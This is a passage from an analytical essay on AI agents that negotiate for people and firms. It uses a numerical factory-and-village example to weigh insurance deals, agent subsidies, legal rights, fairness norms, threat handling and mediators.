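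This is a reason to sign early. If the odds are even today but will be 90 to 10 one way or the other next year, waiting cuts the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016. The paper proves that the expected surplus shrinks over time whatever the starting odds. The side that is ahead may still want to wait, because its bargaining position should improve, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

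The argument also depends on both governments agreeing about the odds and being cautious. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and there aren't enough to satisfy both. A government that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at about 5,000 units and gain nothing from the deal.

The main worry in the paper is that people would make enormous commitments before they were wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. The paper therefore suggests that people should have to show they understand a deal before signing it. An arbiter could later void a deal if one side had badly misjudged it, given what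 anyone could have known at the time. Other rules could limit how people use what they win, for instance by forbidding weapons, or prevent anyone from staking more than a tenth of their future resources.

The limit on stakes is meant for individuals, but it would also suit the two powers. Suppose each promises to give the other a tenth of its winnings if it wins. The winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would have 1,001. On the paper's scale, this gamble is worth about as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split. The smaller promise would bring much of the benefit of an even split, and the winner would have less reason to break it.

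The winner might still break the agreement. A reader of Forethought's summary objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals, and nobody has tested the AI enforcers that might prevent this. The paper also suggests keeping both sides vulnerable while they grow, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did by limiting defences against nuclear attack. This approach could fail if one side secretly gained a decisive lead.

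The two governments would also be dividing all 10,000 units between themselves, much as Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. The paper argues that a world with two centres of power would be more diverse than a world with one, which seems right. But a country that cannot win the race has no chance of victory to bargain with, so this kind of uncertainty gives neither power a reason to offer it anything.

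### Sharing because it is right

Someone who has won everything might still share because they think it's right, and great wealth would make the sacrifice small. Suppose utility is the base-10 logarithm of wealth. If a winner with 10,000 units gives away 1%, their utility falls from 4 to 3.996. The gift takes the loser from 1 unit to 101, which raises the loser's utility from 0 to about 2. Even a small concern for the loser would justify the gift.

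Suppose the factory's owner pays the village 25 because the village could otherwise refuse to sign. The payment will fall if the owner finds a cheaper valley, but not if the owner is paying because the villagers seem to deserve the money. The amounts may differ too, since an owner acting from conviction might pay much more or less than the village could win by bargaining. As long as the village has leverage, outsiders can't easily tell why the owner is paying.

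Votes for women in Britain are a useful case because the suffragettes had weak leverage. They bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they could not threaten a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think the main cause was a change in values. They also note that letting women vote was unlikely to move much wealth from rich to poor, so the elite could act on its conscience without losing much.

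It is less clear that people become generous just because they can afford to. Players in dictator games give money away, but they are dividing small sums that an experimenter has just handed them. Rich countries as a group give well under 1% of their national income in foreign aid, although the money would matter far more to the recipients.

The people most likely to win such a race may also not have logarithmic utility. A government with a rival may want every unit for its defence, and someone who hopes to settle as many planets as possible may value the last unit almost as much as the first. People who live on gifts also have no say in how much they get or what they must do to keep it.

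### When the strong no longer need anyone

Even dictators have needed people to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears, and people will find it harder to defend their votes and incomes. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, so loyal delegates would not prevent it.

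Suppose machines raise the value of the factory's agreement with the village from 100 to 1,000, but the factory could earn 995 without the villagers. Nobody else needs their labour either, so they would get only 1 on their own. The agreement then adds only 4 to what the two sides could earn separately, and dividing that equally leaves the village with 3, compared with 25 before. A gift of 1% of the factory's income, about 10, would now be worth more to the villagers than the 3 they could get by bargaining.

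The franchise model also implies that if workers could never threaten a revolution, the rich would have no selfish reason to offer them anything. That may happen if robots replace the police and the army.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the argument but puts less weight on taxes, since ordinary people already have little influence. He worries more that they would no longer be able to strike or rebel. He reports that the economist Tyler Cowen was less convinced, and thinks Cowen wrongly assumed that people would own the AI systems and therefore control them. Cowen may be right about ownership, but that wouldn't help the village, because a factory owner who fully controls his machines still doesn't need the villagers.

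A better objection is that many people already have the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, voters keep taxing the rich after the threat of revolution has passed. Oil wealth is a rough comparison because it also lets a government do without much of its people's labour and taxes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, while Saudi Arabia's monarchs have shared some of the money but not their power. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But both states still need soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and a government with AI systems in those jobs might not need such people.

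*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests several remedies, including taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates that faithfully represent their interests. Such delegates could warn the villagers early and help them organise, but a strike would still be ineffective once nobody needed the villagers' work.

Automation would not affect every reason for sharing in the same way:

| Why the strong might concede | When the reason holds | If AI replaces nearly all human work |
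|---|---|---|
| Fair terms last longer | The weak can make a breakdown costly, and the strong are patient | It fades unless the weak can still do damage |
| Concessions prevent a revolt | The threat is real, and repression would cost more than sharing | It fades as machines replace police and soldiers |
| Sharing insures against losing | Both sides are cautious and uncertain who will win, and someone can hold the winner to the deal | It survives between close rivals but does nothing for people who can't win |
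| Sharing is right | The strong believe this and can share cheaply | It becomes cheaper, but the weak can't insist on it |

Workers who expect AI to replace them are in a similar position to nineteenth-century workers who could only occasionally threaten a revolution. While they have leverage, they would do better to use it to get something harder to take back than a promised payment, such as political rights or part ownership of the machines.

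## Giving everyone a good delegate or different starting rights

A government can help the village even if the factory has no reason to share. It could pay for a delegate as good as the factory's, or change the law so that the village starts from a stronger position. Optimists usually offer these two remedies when asked about inequality, and Krier discusses both.

### Public defenders for bargaining

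Krier suggests that governments or charities provide a basic agent to people who can't afford a good one, as courts provide public defenders. He compares the expense to building public roads. The money could come as vouchers, like those Swedish parents use to choose a school. He would give generous vouchers for health care choices, legal representation and democratic decisions, but not for arguments about parking or lawn ornaments. Because someone would have to decide what counts as essential, he also considers giving everyone an allowance of computing power to use as they like. He thinks a mixture might work best.

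Many of the bargains in his own essay are hard to place on that list. The parents of the child with asthma would call the diesel fumes on their street a health matter, but an official might class them under traffic. An allowance avoids this argument but pays only for the negotiating, so the parents could have a superb agent and still have no money to offer the truck's operator.

Krier expects the subsidy to stay small because he thinks the cost of agents will approach zero. He writes that legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. But a negotiator, unlike a phone, is less useful to you when the other side has a better one. Suppose each side's bargaining weight equals its share of the total computing power used, and the factory uses seven units while the village uses three. If the price falls by 90% and both buy ten times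 as much, the factory's weight is still 0.7. Cheaper computing narrows the gap only if extra computing eventually stops helping.

The stakes also limit what anyone will spend on a delegate. The factory gains 6 by raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.7, so it won't pay more than 6 for the better delegate. Hardly anyone will pay for a premium agent to negotiate a deal worth a few cents, like a truck's toll, and a free one is probably good enough. But a premium agent is well worth buying for a deal about a job, a house or years of smoke, so free agents would do least to equalise the bargains that matter most.

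### What a free agent leaves unequal

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways access to agents can differ. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast it works, how often it fails, which databases and services it can use, and its temperament. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. A factory with thousands of them could study every household separately and rehearse the talks many times before making an offer.

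These advantages can reinforce each other, and equal agents wouldn't remove every difference, because some people are better at using them. Giving everyone a free agent would ensure that nobody went without one and raise the lowest quality, but some people could still have better agents or more of them. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell basic agents cheaply and charge more for better planning, more tools and large groups of agents. They also think the gap might stop mattering if better models add little for most tasks and prices keep falling. Their paper is a conceptual analysis without new measurements, but the simulations and Anthropic's trial suggest that the gap still mattered in bargaining in 2025.

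The problem is harder to solve between countries. Limits on chip exports have already led manufacturers to make weaker chips for some markets, and Sharp and colleagues think companies could sell weaker "export versions" of agents too. A small state might then have to rely on a worse delegate than its opponent's in treaty negotiations, and no government has authority over both states and could pay for a better one.

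Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, mention another proposal, to give agents credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. They warn that a solution "is not likely to come easily". Matching could work for a shopper with many sellers to choose from, but the village has only one factory to deal with, and it may lose the deal if its own agent refuses to talk to a stronger one. The factory could also send an agent certified as weak to the talks and have a stronger one plan every move in private.

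Most of their paper addresses a more basic obstacle, that websites can shut agents out. Platforms often block or slow down agents under rules written for older bots, sometimes in secret. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over agent access, and Pattison and colleagues think the case is producing a legal standard that would require the platform's permission as well as the user's. They propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms. Without such a rule, even an excellent free agent could be unable to compare prices.

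Pattison and colleagues take inequality between agents seriously, but they consider it an open question whether agent inequality is worse than the inequality people already face. They think agents could do a lot to reduce platforms' power over users.

### The record of free lawyers

Krier's comparison with public defenders is good, but public defenders have a mixed record. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) that states must provide a lawyer for anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and can't afford one. A 1973 national standard allows each public defender up to 150 felony cases a year, or about 14 hours per case, and many defenders have had far more cases than the standard allows.

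In Philadelphia, the right to a free lawyer did not guarantee poor murder defendants equally good ones. For years, the city assigned about one in five of them to its salaried public defenders and the rest to private lawyers, whom the courts paid low fees. The assignment was practically random. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that, compared with the private lawyers, the public defenders reduced their clients' conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%.

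Americans have no general right to a free lawyer in civil cases such as evictions and debts. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In a randomised trial in a Massachusetts district court, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy found that about two thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those offered only limited help. But a similar trial in a nearby housing court found no clear difference.

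Software could avoid the caseload problem, because copies of one good agent can serve everyone. A government could still cut the computing budget, and people would probably not notice that their agent negotiated slightly worse. Even a good agent, like a good lawyer in a plea bargain, could not change the penalties the law allows.

### What governments provide so far

South Korea has the most ambitious scheme. In July 2026 it invited companies to build a free chatbot and a public-service agent for all 52 million of its people (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The government has since chosen three groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, and aims in the long term for roughly one agent per citizen (TechRadar, *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*). The agents should eventually find government programmes, submit applications, and make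 reservations and payments.

The South Korean government is supplying 512 advanced Nvidia chips this year, or about one for every 100,000 people, though the companies must invest their own money too. Digital Trends' *South Korea wants to give every citizen free, unlimited access* reports that public support should run until the end of 2030, but its size from 2027 depends on yearly budgets. Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* that the cost of unlimited use is still uncertain. This is a reason to be cautious about Krier's claim that costs will fall towards zero.

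Other countries have smaller schemes. Malta offers something like a voucher, giving citizens who complete an online AI course a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. In September 2026 the Philippines added a free assistant based on Google's Gemini to its government app. The assistant answers questions about public services and translates between local languages, according to Philstar's *Government launches AI on eGovPH superapp* (2026).

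These services could help people claim benefits they would otherwise miss, but as described, none of them would bargain with a company for its user. If they later start to negotiate, loyalty will become a problem again. SK Telecom and KT are phone companies, so a Korean who wants a cheaper phone contract might have to rely on an agent that her own phone company built.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, would make large platforms admit registered agents on the same terms as their users, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The agents would owe a duty of loyalty that users could not waive. The bill was in committee when the firm wrote about it.

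It also says agents must show the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person. That sets a minimum standard, but an ordinarily prudent agent can still lose to an exceptional one. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), which describes an earlier draft, lets providers charge users and mentions no public money for people who can't pay.

The British public research agency ARIA is funding open-source tools for agents that negotiate and make contracts with each other. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) cites Krier's essay and warns that such tools will worsen inequality unless everyone can use them. It leaves open how to ensure this.

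### Equal delegates and unequal rights

If one of these schemes works perfectly and gives the village a delegate as good as the factory's, the division only moves from 81 for the factory and 19 for the village to 75 and 25. The village's gain of 6 is worth having, but the factory can still count on 60 without a deal.

Changing the law can do much more. Suppose the factory also pollutes the village's river, and a new law gives the village a right to clean water. Without the village's permission, the factory has to stop most of its production. No agreement now leaves the factory with 20 and the village with 40. The surplus is 40, so equal delegates divide the 100 into 40 for the factory and 60 for the village. These numbers are only illustrative, like the ones used earlier for a right to clean air, but they allow a comparison of the two remedies:

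| Starting rights | Factory's delegate is better (weight 0.7) | Equal delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Factory may pollute | 81 and 19 | 75 and 25 |
| Village has a right to clean water | 48 and 52 | 40 and 60 |

With the right but a worse delegate, the village gets 52. That is more than twice what it gets with an equal delegate and no right, and more than the 40 that a perfect negotiator could have won under the old law.

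The two remedies also help each other, because a right is worth little to people who can't enforce it. Suppose the village has the right but only an even chance of getting a court to uphold it. Without an agreement, the factory would average 40 and the village 25, so equal bargaining would give them 57.5 and 42.5. A delegate that could document every discharge and file the case correctly might make enforcement almost certain, which would raise the village's share to 60. That gain of 17.5 is nearly three times what the village got from better bargaining, so a public agent might do more good by handling legal claims than by negotiating.

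Who holds a right can affect what happens as well as who pays. Suppose driving down the street is worth 1,000 to the truck's operator. The parents of the child with asthma can afford to pay at most 500 to keep the truck away, but they wouldn't accept less than 5,000 to let it in. The truck drives through if the operator has the right to use the street, and stays out if the parents have the right to refuse. Bargaining changes neither outcome, even if it is free. Coase's cattle-raiser kept the same herd under both laws, but that result depends on people valuing a right equally whether they are buying or selling it.

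Krier accepts this and gives two reasons for it. Poor people can't offer much for a right they don't have, and people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He leaves open whether agents should correct or respect the second tendency. In the parents' case there may be nothing to correct, since the difference could come entirely from their lack of money.

New rights can be less valuable if the factory can leave. If it could earn 60 in a valley with weaker laws, it would refuse to settle for 40. The village would have to let it have 60 and keep 40, which is no more than the village would get from clean water alone. This is still better than 25, but a law covering every valley would protect the village better than a local one.

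### Who sets the starting rights

Under the new law, the factory gets 40 instead of 75. Its loyal delegate would never agree to that, so someone has to impose the change. Krier thinks that bargaining should start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have established, and that democratic politics should change those rights where necessary. There is a good case for this, because people build factories and buy houses on the basis of existing rights, and few would invest if every right were open to challenge each day.

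Existing law doesn't support Krier's best-known example, though. In most places a delivery truck may use a public street without paying the residents, so a legislature would first have to give residents the right to charge for fumes. Many of the bargains he hopes for would need new rights like this, because nobody wrote detailed rules for deals that were impractical to make.

He also wants to keep some decisions out of the market. Commercial matters such as delivery routes would depend on how much people will pay, but everyone would have an equal vote on community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. This protects people who would lose any bidding contest. However, Krier uses an ugly new building in a residential neighbourhood as an example of a problem that bargaining can solve, and neighbourhood character as an example of something to decide by vote.

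He writes that agents could switch between the two methods as needed, but a loyal delegate would argue for whichever one favoured its principal. The factory's delegate would say that smoke is a commercial matter, and the villagers' delegates would say that it is a community matter. Voting also has a weakness, because neighbours who like fast deliveries may outvote the only family on the street that has a child with asthma. Someone has to decide in advance which questions go to a vote, and that decision can matter as much as the starting rights.

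The most serious objection is that the factory may also use its money to influence the vote. It would pay up to 35 to stop the new law. The villagers would together gain the same 35 from it, but that is only 0.0035 for each of the 10,000 households, so few would read the bill. Agents could help by reading every bill and telling people what they stand to lose. But Sharp and colleagues point out that rich organisations could use large numbers of agents to flood public consultations and produce personalised propaganda. Krier admits that democratic systems are already "captured, and dysfunctional" and expects agents to improve them. That improvement depends on citizens having good agents, and a captured legislature has little reason to pay for those.

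Researchers disagree about how strongly money already shapes policy. Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed US policy changes in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that rich people and organised business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that when they disagreed, the middle-income group got its way almost as often as the rich. Democracies have also changed rights against the wishes of powerful companies, as when the US Clean Air Act of 1970 made many factories cut pollution they had been free to emit.

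Even where money has little influence, starting from existing law favours whoever it already protects. To get its right to clean water, the village may need a majority in two chambers, a willing president and a court victory, whereas the factory can block that right by winning at any one of these stages.

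## Building fairness norms into the delegates

A village that can't change the law might still do better if the delegates followed a *fairness norm*, a rule for dividing gains that doesn't depend only on each side's power. Developers could build one into their agents, or a government could require them to.

The factory can still count on 60 without an agreement, so a self-interested owner would reject an even split of 50 each. A fairness norm can therefore only move the village's share between 10 and 40. Counting the drained fishing lake as a past wrong would give the village 35, which is within that range. Starting from a right to clean air would give it 55, which the factory would refuse unless the law already recognised that right.

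### Four rules for dividing the gains

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four well-known bargaining rules. Nash's rule makes the product of the two sides' gains from a deal as large as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. The utilitarian rule makes the total payoff as large as possible, regardless of what each side would get without a deal.

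In the example, the factory and the village could each gain at most 30. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each of them half of that, which leads to 75 and 25. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule give the same result. The utilitarian rule ranks all full divisions equally, because each adds up to 100.

The rules come apart if the village needs the money more. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, under which every doubling of money matters equally, they give:

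| Rule | Money measures utility | Every doubling matters equally |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75 and 25 | 77 and 23 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 75 and 25 | 77 and 23 |
| Egalitarian | 75 and 25 | 86 and 14 |
| Utilitarian | Any full division | 60 and 40 |

The egalitarian rule produces such a lopsided split because equal gains in utility now mean equal percentage gains. Both sides get 43% more than they had, but the village had only 10, so its gain is small. Under the utilitarian rule, the best split is 50 and 50. Since the factory refuses that, the result is 60 and 40, the closest split it will accept. A village that picked its delegate's norm by name could easily pick the one that leaves it worst off.

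Both of these rules require someone to compare the factory's utility with the village's. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's don't, which makes them easier to agree on, but they also can't give the village extra for being poor.

Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, neither side ends up with less when there is more to divide, which Nash's rule doesn't guarantee. But a limit on what one side could have won can change the result. Suppose the factory's lenders forbid it to leave the village with more than 25. Nash's rule still gives the factory 75 and the village 25. The limit lowers the most the village could gain to 15, while the factory's maximum gain is still 30, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lets the factory gain twice as much as the village, and they settle at 80 and 20. A factory that expected this rule could ask its lenders for such a limit.

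### Telling a threat from a refusal

A norm can also specify which threats delegates should ignore. If the village's delegate ignores the factory's threat to burn a dirtier fuel, and the factory knows the delegate will do so, the factory gains nothing from the threat and the division returns from 79 and 21 to 75 and 25.

The delegate then has to tell a threat from a plain refusal to deal. Elhauge (2016) suggests a test in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* for the law of duress and blackmail, which condemns some threats to do lawful things and allows others. He considers a threat coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if making the threat had been impossible. A man who plays loud music because he likes it and offers to turn it down for $10 is proposing a trade. If he plays it only to get his neighbours to pay him to stop, his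 threat to keep playing is contrived, even though the noise and the price are the same.

By this test the dirty fuel is a contrived threat, because the factory would lose money by burning it and has no reason to do so except to threaten the village. The ordinary smoke isn't, because the factory would emit it anyway, so the test doesn't change the factory's 60. The villagers' roadblock, which would cost them 3, is also a contrived threat. The village got 27 when both sides made their threats, and it would get 2 less under a norm that ignores both. Ignoring threats helps whichever side is worse at making them, which isn't always the poorer side.

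Refusals are harder to judge by this test. Suppose a baker has one loaf left at closing time and says he will throw it away unless a customer pays for it. He would rather give it away than bin it, so he wouldn't bin it if he couldn't make the threat. Taken literally, the test classes him as an extortionist. It would also class the factory as one when it turns down 65, since 65 is better for it than 60.

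To avoid this, the delegate needs a default, an outcome against which to judge whether the other side is making things worse. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that little besides the default separates extortion from an offer to trade. According to a related post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, one condition for a true threat is that giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default. If the default is no agreement, the dirty fuel doesn't qualify, because the village gets 21 by giving in and only 10 without a deal. If the default is the 25 they would otherwise have agreed on, it does. So the delegate needs some idea of fair terms before it can recognise a threat.

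The factory could also disguise the threat by signing a long contract for the dirty fuel. Burning that fuel might then become the cheapest way to run, in which case the factory would burn it even if there were no one to threaten.

Another approach is to change the bargaining formula. Some rules, like Nash's theory of threats, reward a side for being able to hurt the other more than it hurts itself. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* looks for alternatives that depend less on threats.

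A lot may depend on whether anyone succeeds in building fairness norms into delegates. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expects enormous gains if groups with different values can trade with the help of superintelligent delegates, but warns that threats could destroy most of the value. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat animals unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. Creating something terrible may take fewer resources than creating something equally good, so even a few carried-out threats could cancel out much of the gain from trade. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse on principle to threaten others could lose most of their resources to those who do.

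Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a law against threats or that such a law would last. The factory example suggests why, since the threat is worth 4 to the factory and it would accept a ban only if paid at least that much. The village would then be paying as much as the threat would have cost it. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied the question closely and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

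### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A delegate also needs a policy for offers it considers unfair. If it accepts anything above 10, the factory offers 11. If it refuses everything below 25, two honest delegates whose estimates of what is fair differ by a penny will fail to agree. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested a rule in between, under which the delegate accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

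Suppose two people are dividing $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6, so the responder accepts it with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83%. The proposer then gets $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer.

If the village's delegate refuses, the factory still gets 60, so the calculation has to use the factory's gain above 60. If 25 is fair for the village, the factory's fair gain is 15. Offering the village 15 would raise the factory's gain to 25, so the village's delegate accepts with a probability just under 15/25, or 60%.

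| Offer to the village | Chance that its delegate accepts | Factory's average payoff | Village's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 75 | 25 |
| 20 | Just under 75% | Just under 75 | About 17.5 |
| 15 | Just under 60% | Just under 75 | About 13 |
| 11 | Just under 52% | Just under 75 | About 10.5 |

The village does better this way than by refusing every low offer, and the factory still has no reason to make one. The same method works for threats. If the village gives in to the dirty-fuel threat, the factory gets 79, and if it doesn't, the factory burns the fuel and gets 58. When the village gives in just under 81% of the time, the factory averages less than the 75 it would get without threatening.

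The drawback is that some good deals fail. When the factory offers 15, the two sides together get about 88 on average instead of 100. *Ultimatum Game* presents this loss as deliberate. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can always be efficient while giving nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky wanted to give up as little efficiency as possible while keeping the incentives right.

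Yudkowsky pointed out in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, that the rule depends on knowing what the other side would get elsewhere. If the village's delegate copied the laboratory formula and ignored the 60 the factory could get elsewhere, it would accept an offer of 15 about 88% of the time, and the factory would average 82. The factory can also lie. If it convinces the delegate that it could get 70 elsewhere, dividing the gains equally gives the factory 80 and the village 20, so the delegate accepts 20 every time.

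The delegate also has to keep its word when the result of the random draw is to refuse. At that point 15 is still better for the village than 10, so a delegate that considered only this deal would sign. To prevent this, the delegate has to commit beforehand to following the draw, in a way the factory can check.

Whether a delegate's refusals deter low offers also depends on how other villages' delegates behave. Suppose that, to be safe, most delegates accept an offer of 15 only 55% of the time, while a few accept anything. If the factory can't tell them apart and more than one in nine is a pushover, it earns more by offering everyone 15. *Ultimatum Game* gives a similar reason why people may sensibly be harsher than the rule. In one set of experiments it cites, people accepted $3 out of $10 45% of the time, while under the rule they would have accepted it about 71% of the time. If the factory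 can tell which delegates are pushovers, it can offer them 11 and make fair offers to the others.

Nobody had derived the rule from more basic principles when Yudkowsky's page appeared. The rule also takes the fair amount as given, so it can only enforce a fairness norm that comes from elsewhere.

### When delegates disagree about fairness

Suppose the village thinks 40 is fair and the factory sincerely thinks 25 is. A payment of 40 would leave the factory with no gain, so any smaller offer gives it more than the village thinks is fair, and the village's delegate accepts with probability zero. The factory offers 25, the village refuses, and they are back at 60 and 10.

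Less extreme disagreements are also expensive. If the factory always offers 25, the results are:

| What the village thinks is fair | Chance that it accepts 25 | Village's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 30 | Just under 67% | About 20 |
| 35 | Just under 33% | About 15 |
| 40 | Never | 10 |

The village loses one unit on average for each extra unit it thinks it deserves. Yudkowsky regards this as a strength, because nobody gains by inflating their idea of a fair share. But if the factory owes the village something for the lake and 35 really is fair, the village loses 10 even though its view is correct, because the factory holds a view that suits it. The rule favours whoever has more influence over what people generally consider fair, and a rich company can pay for advertising and experts.

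Yudkowsky's earlier post also allows compromises in which each side gets less than it thinks is fair. One reader proposed that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. If the village thinks a fair split is 65 for the factory and 35 for itself, and the factory thinks it is 75 and 25, the factory gets 65 and the village 25. The remaining 10 is wasted, but the village does better than under the random rule, which gives it an average of only 15 and the factory about the same 65. Another reader objected that the factory would get its 65 however badly the village did, so it would have no reason to be generous. A small penalty for each step away from fairness would fix that.

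Stastny and colleagues tested such disagreements with simple learning programs. In one game, two players must choose the same option to get anything. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first is best by the utilitarian rule because its total is larger, and the second is best by the egalitarian rule. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is best by Nash's rule. All three choices are defensible, but if the programs stick to different ones, both get nothing.

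Programs trained separately usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so. In games like this one, they did slightly worse if they followed the same norm and much worse if they followed different ones. Some treated a different norm as cheating and punished it. Stastny and colleagues then built programs that could switch norms when they detected that the other player was following a different one. These failed to coordinate only when no norm was acceptable to both players. But a flexible program ended up following the norm of an opponent that would not switch, so flexibility is another weakness that opponents can exploit. A delegate that accepts either 40 or 25 as fair will get 25 from a factory that accepts only 25.

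The programs were much simpler than today's language models, which can discuss their reasons. The programs also had exact information about what each outcome was worth to the other player. Real delegates may therefore find compromises that these programs couldn't, or may argue longer because each doubts the other's stated needs.

Disagreements like these can arise even when every delegate obeys its principal. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that well-aligned AI systems could fail to reach agreement, with catastrophic results if the stakes are high enough. He thinks developers would have to coordinate beforehand, either on compatible systems or on one joint system. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* looks for a strategy that each side would have its own reason to adopt. Such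 a strategy would avoid some of the waste, but it wouldn't by itself make the terms fair.

### Who would choose a fair delegate

In an earlier example, the factory got 81 with a better negotiator. A delegate that divides the gains equally would get it 75. Unless the owner wants to be fair, this delegate isn't fully loyal, because it gives away 6 that belongs to the owner, who would probably buy a different delegate.

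The village has no such conflict, because a delegate that visibly refuses unfair offers with the right probability can earn it 25, while a more compliant one would get it 11. A loyal delegate should therefore adopt this rule if it can. The factory's delegate can then offer 25 and remain fully loyal, since a lower offer would no longer earn the factory more. It is therefore more realistic to build fairness norms into the weaker side's delegates than to expect strong parties to buy generous ones.

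As with refusals in the ultimatum game, this works less well when the factory needs only a majority of households, or when a family is too desperate to refuse. A company that supplied delegates to thousands of households could help by giving every delegate the same refusal rule, because a factory would then lose a lot by making low offers. But some customers would lose deals they wanted and might switch to a supplier that let them sign.

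A government could instead require every delegate to follow a fairness norm. That would conflict with a strict duty of loyalty like the one in the AI AGENT Act, at least where the duty covers the stronger side's delegate and users can't waive it. Lawmakers would have to say which duty comes first. The factory could also get around the norm by sending a human lawyer, who wouldn't be bound by it, or by exaggerating its alternatives to a deal.

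A shared protocol might be easier to adopt. Both delegates would report what their principals could get elsewhere, and a trusted program would check the figures and propose a division. But if joining is voluntary, a factory that expects 81 from bargaining freely won't join a protocol that gives it 75. It might join if free bargaining often failed or cost a lot, or if everyone it wanted to deal with used only the protocol.

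### Mediators and the poisoned apple

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) suggests intervening earlier, when people choose their delegates. Each person's choice affects how well everyone else's agent does, so choices that make sense individually can leave them all worse off. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, could forbid some models or tools, pay people to use others, or recommend a combination.

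Sometimes a mediator can make an outcome both fair and efficient. Suppose two firms each choose a format for their agents' messages. One format pays them 5 and 3, the other pays 3 and 5, and both lose 2 if they choose differently. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the winning format to both. Each firm averages 4, and neither gains by ignoring the advice. But the firms' positions here are symmetric. A coin toss can't give the village an even chance of the factory's 90, because the factory would refuse to take part.

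Another of their examples shows how a mediator can raise the total without making the result fairer. Two sides each get 3.90 when one of them uses a tool that improves its bargaining position. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the split becomes unequal, as the side that used the tool drops to 3.85 and the other rises to 4.62.

Madmon and Tennenholtz used data from bargaining between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to most of Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice, raised it by 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff. These percentages don't show how the sides shared the gain. They say a mediator could aim for equal payoffs instead, but they did not report results for this.

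They acknowledge that the side with the advantage may lose, and suggest that a mediator could make only changes that leave nobody worse off. That would help with adoption. But if the starting point is the present, it also protects every existing advantage, so the mediator could never move the factory from 81 to 75.

Even a regulator who cares only about equality can fail. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) models a regulator who sets the rules of a market, such as whether agents may exchange messages and how long they may bargain. Two players, Alice and Bob, then each choose an AI model to represent them. The regulator picks the rules that lead to the most equal payoffs.

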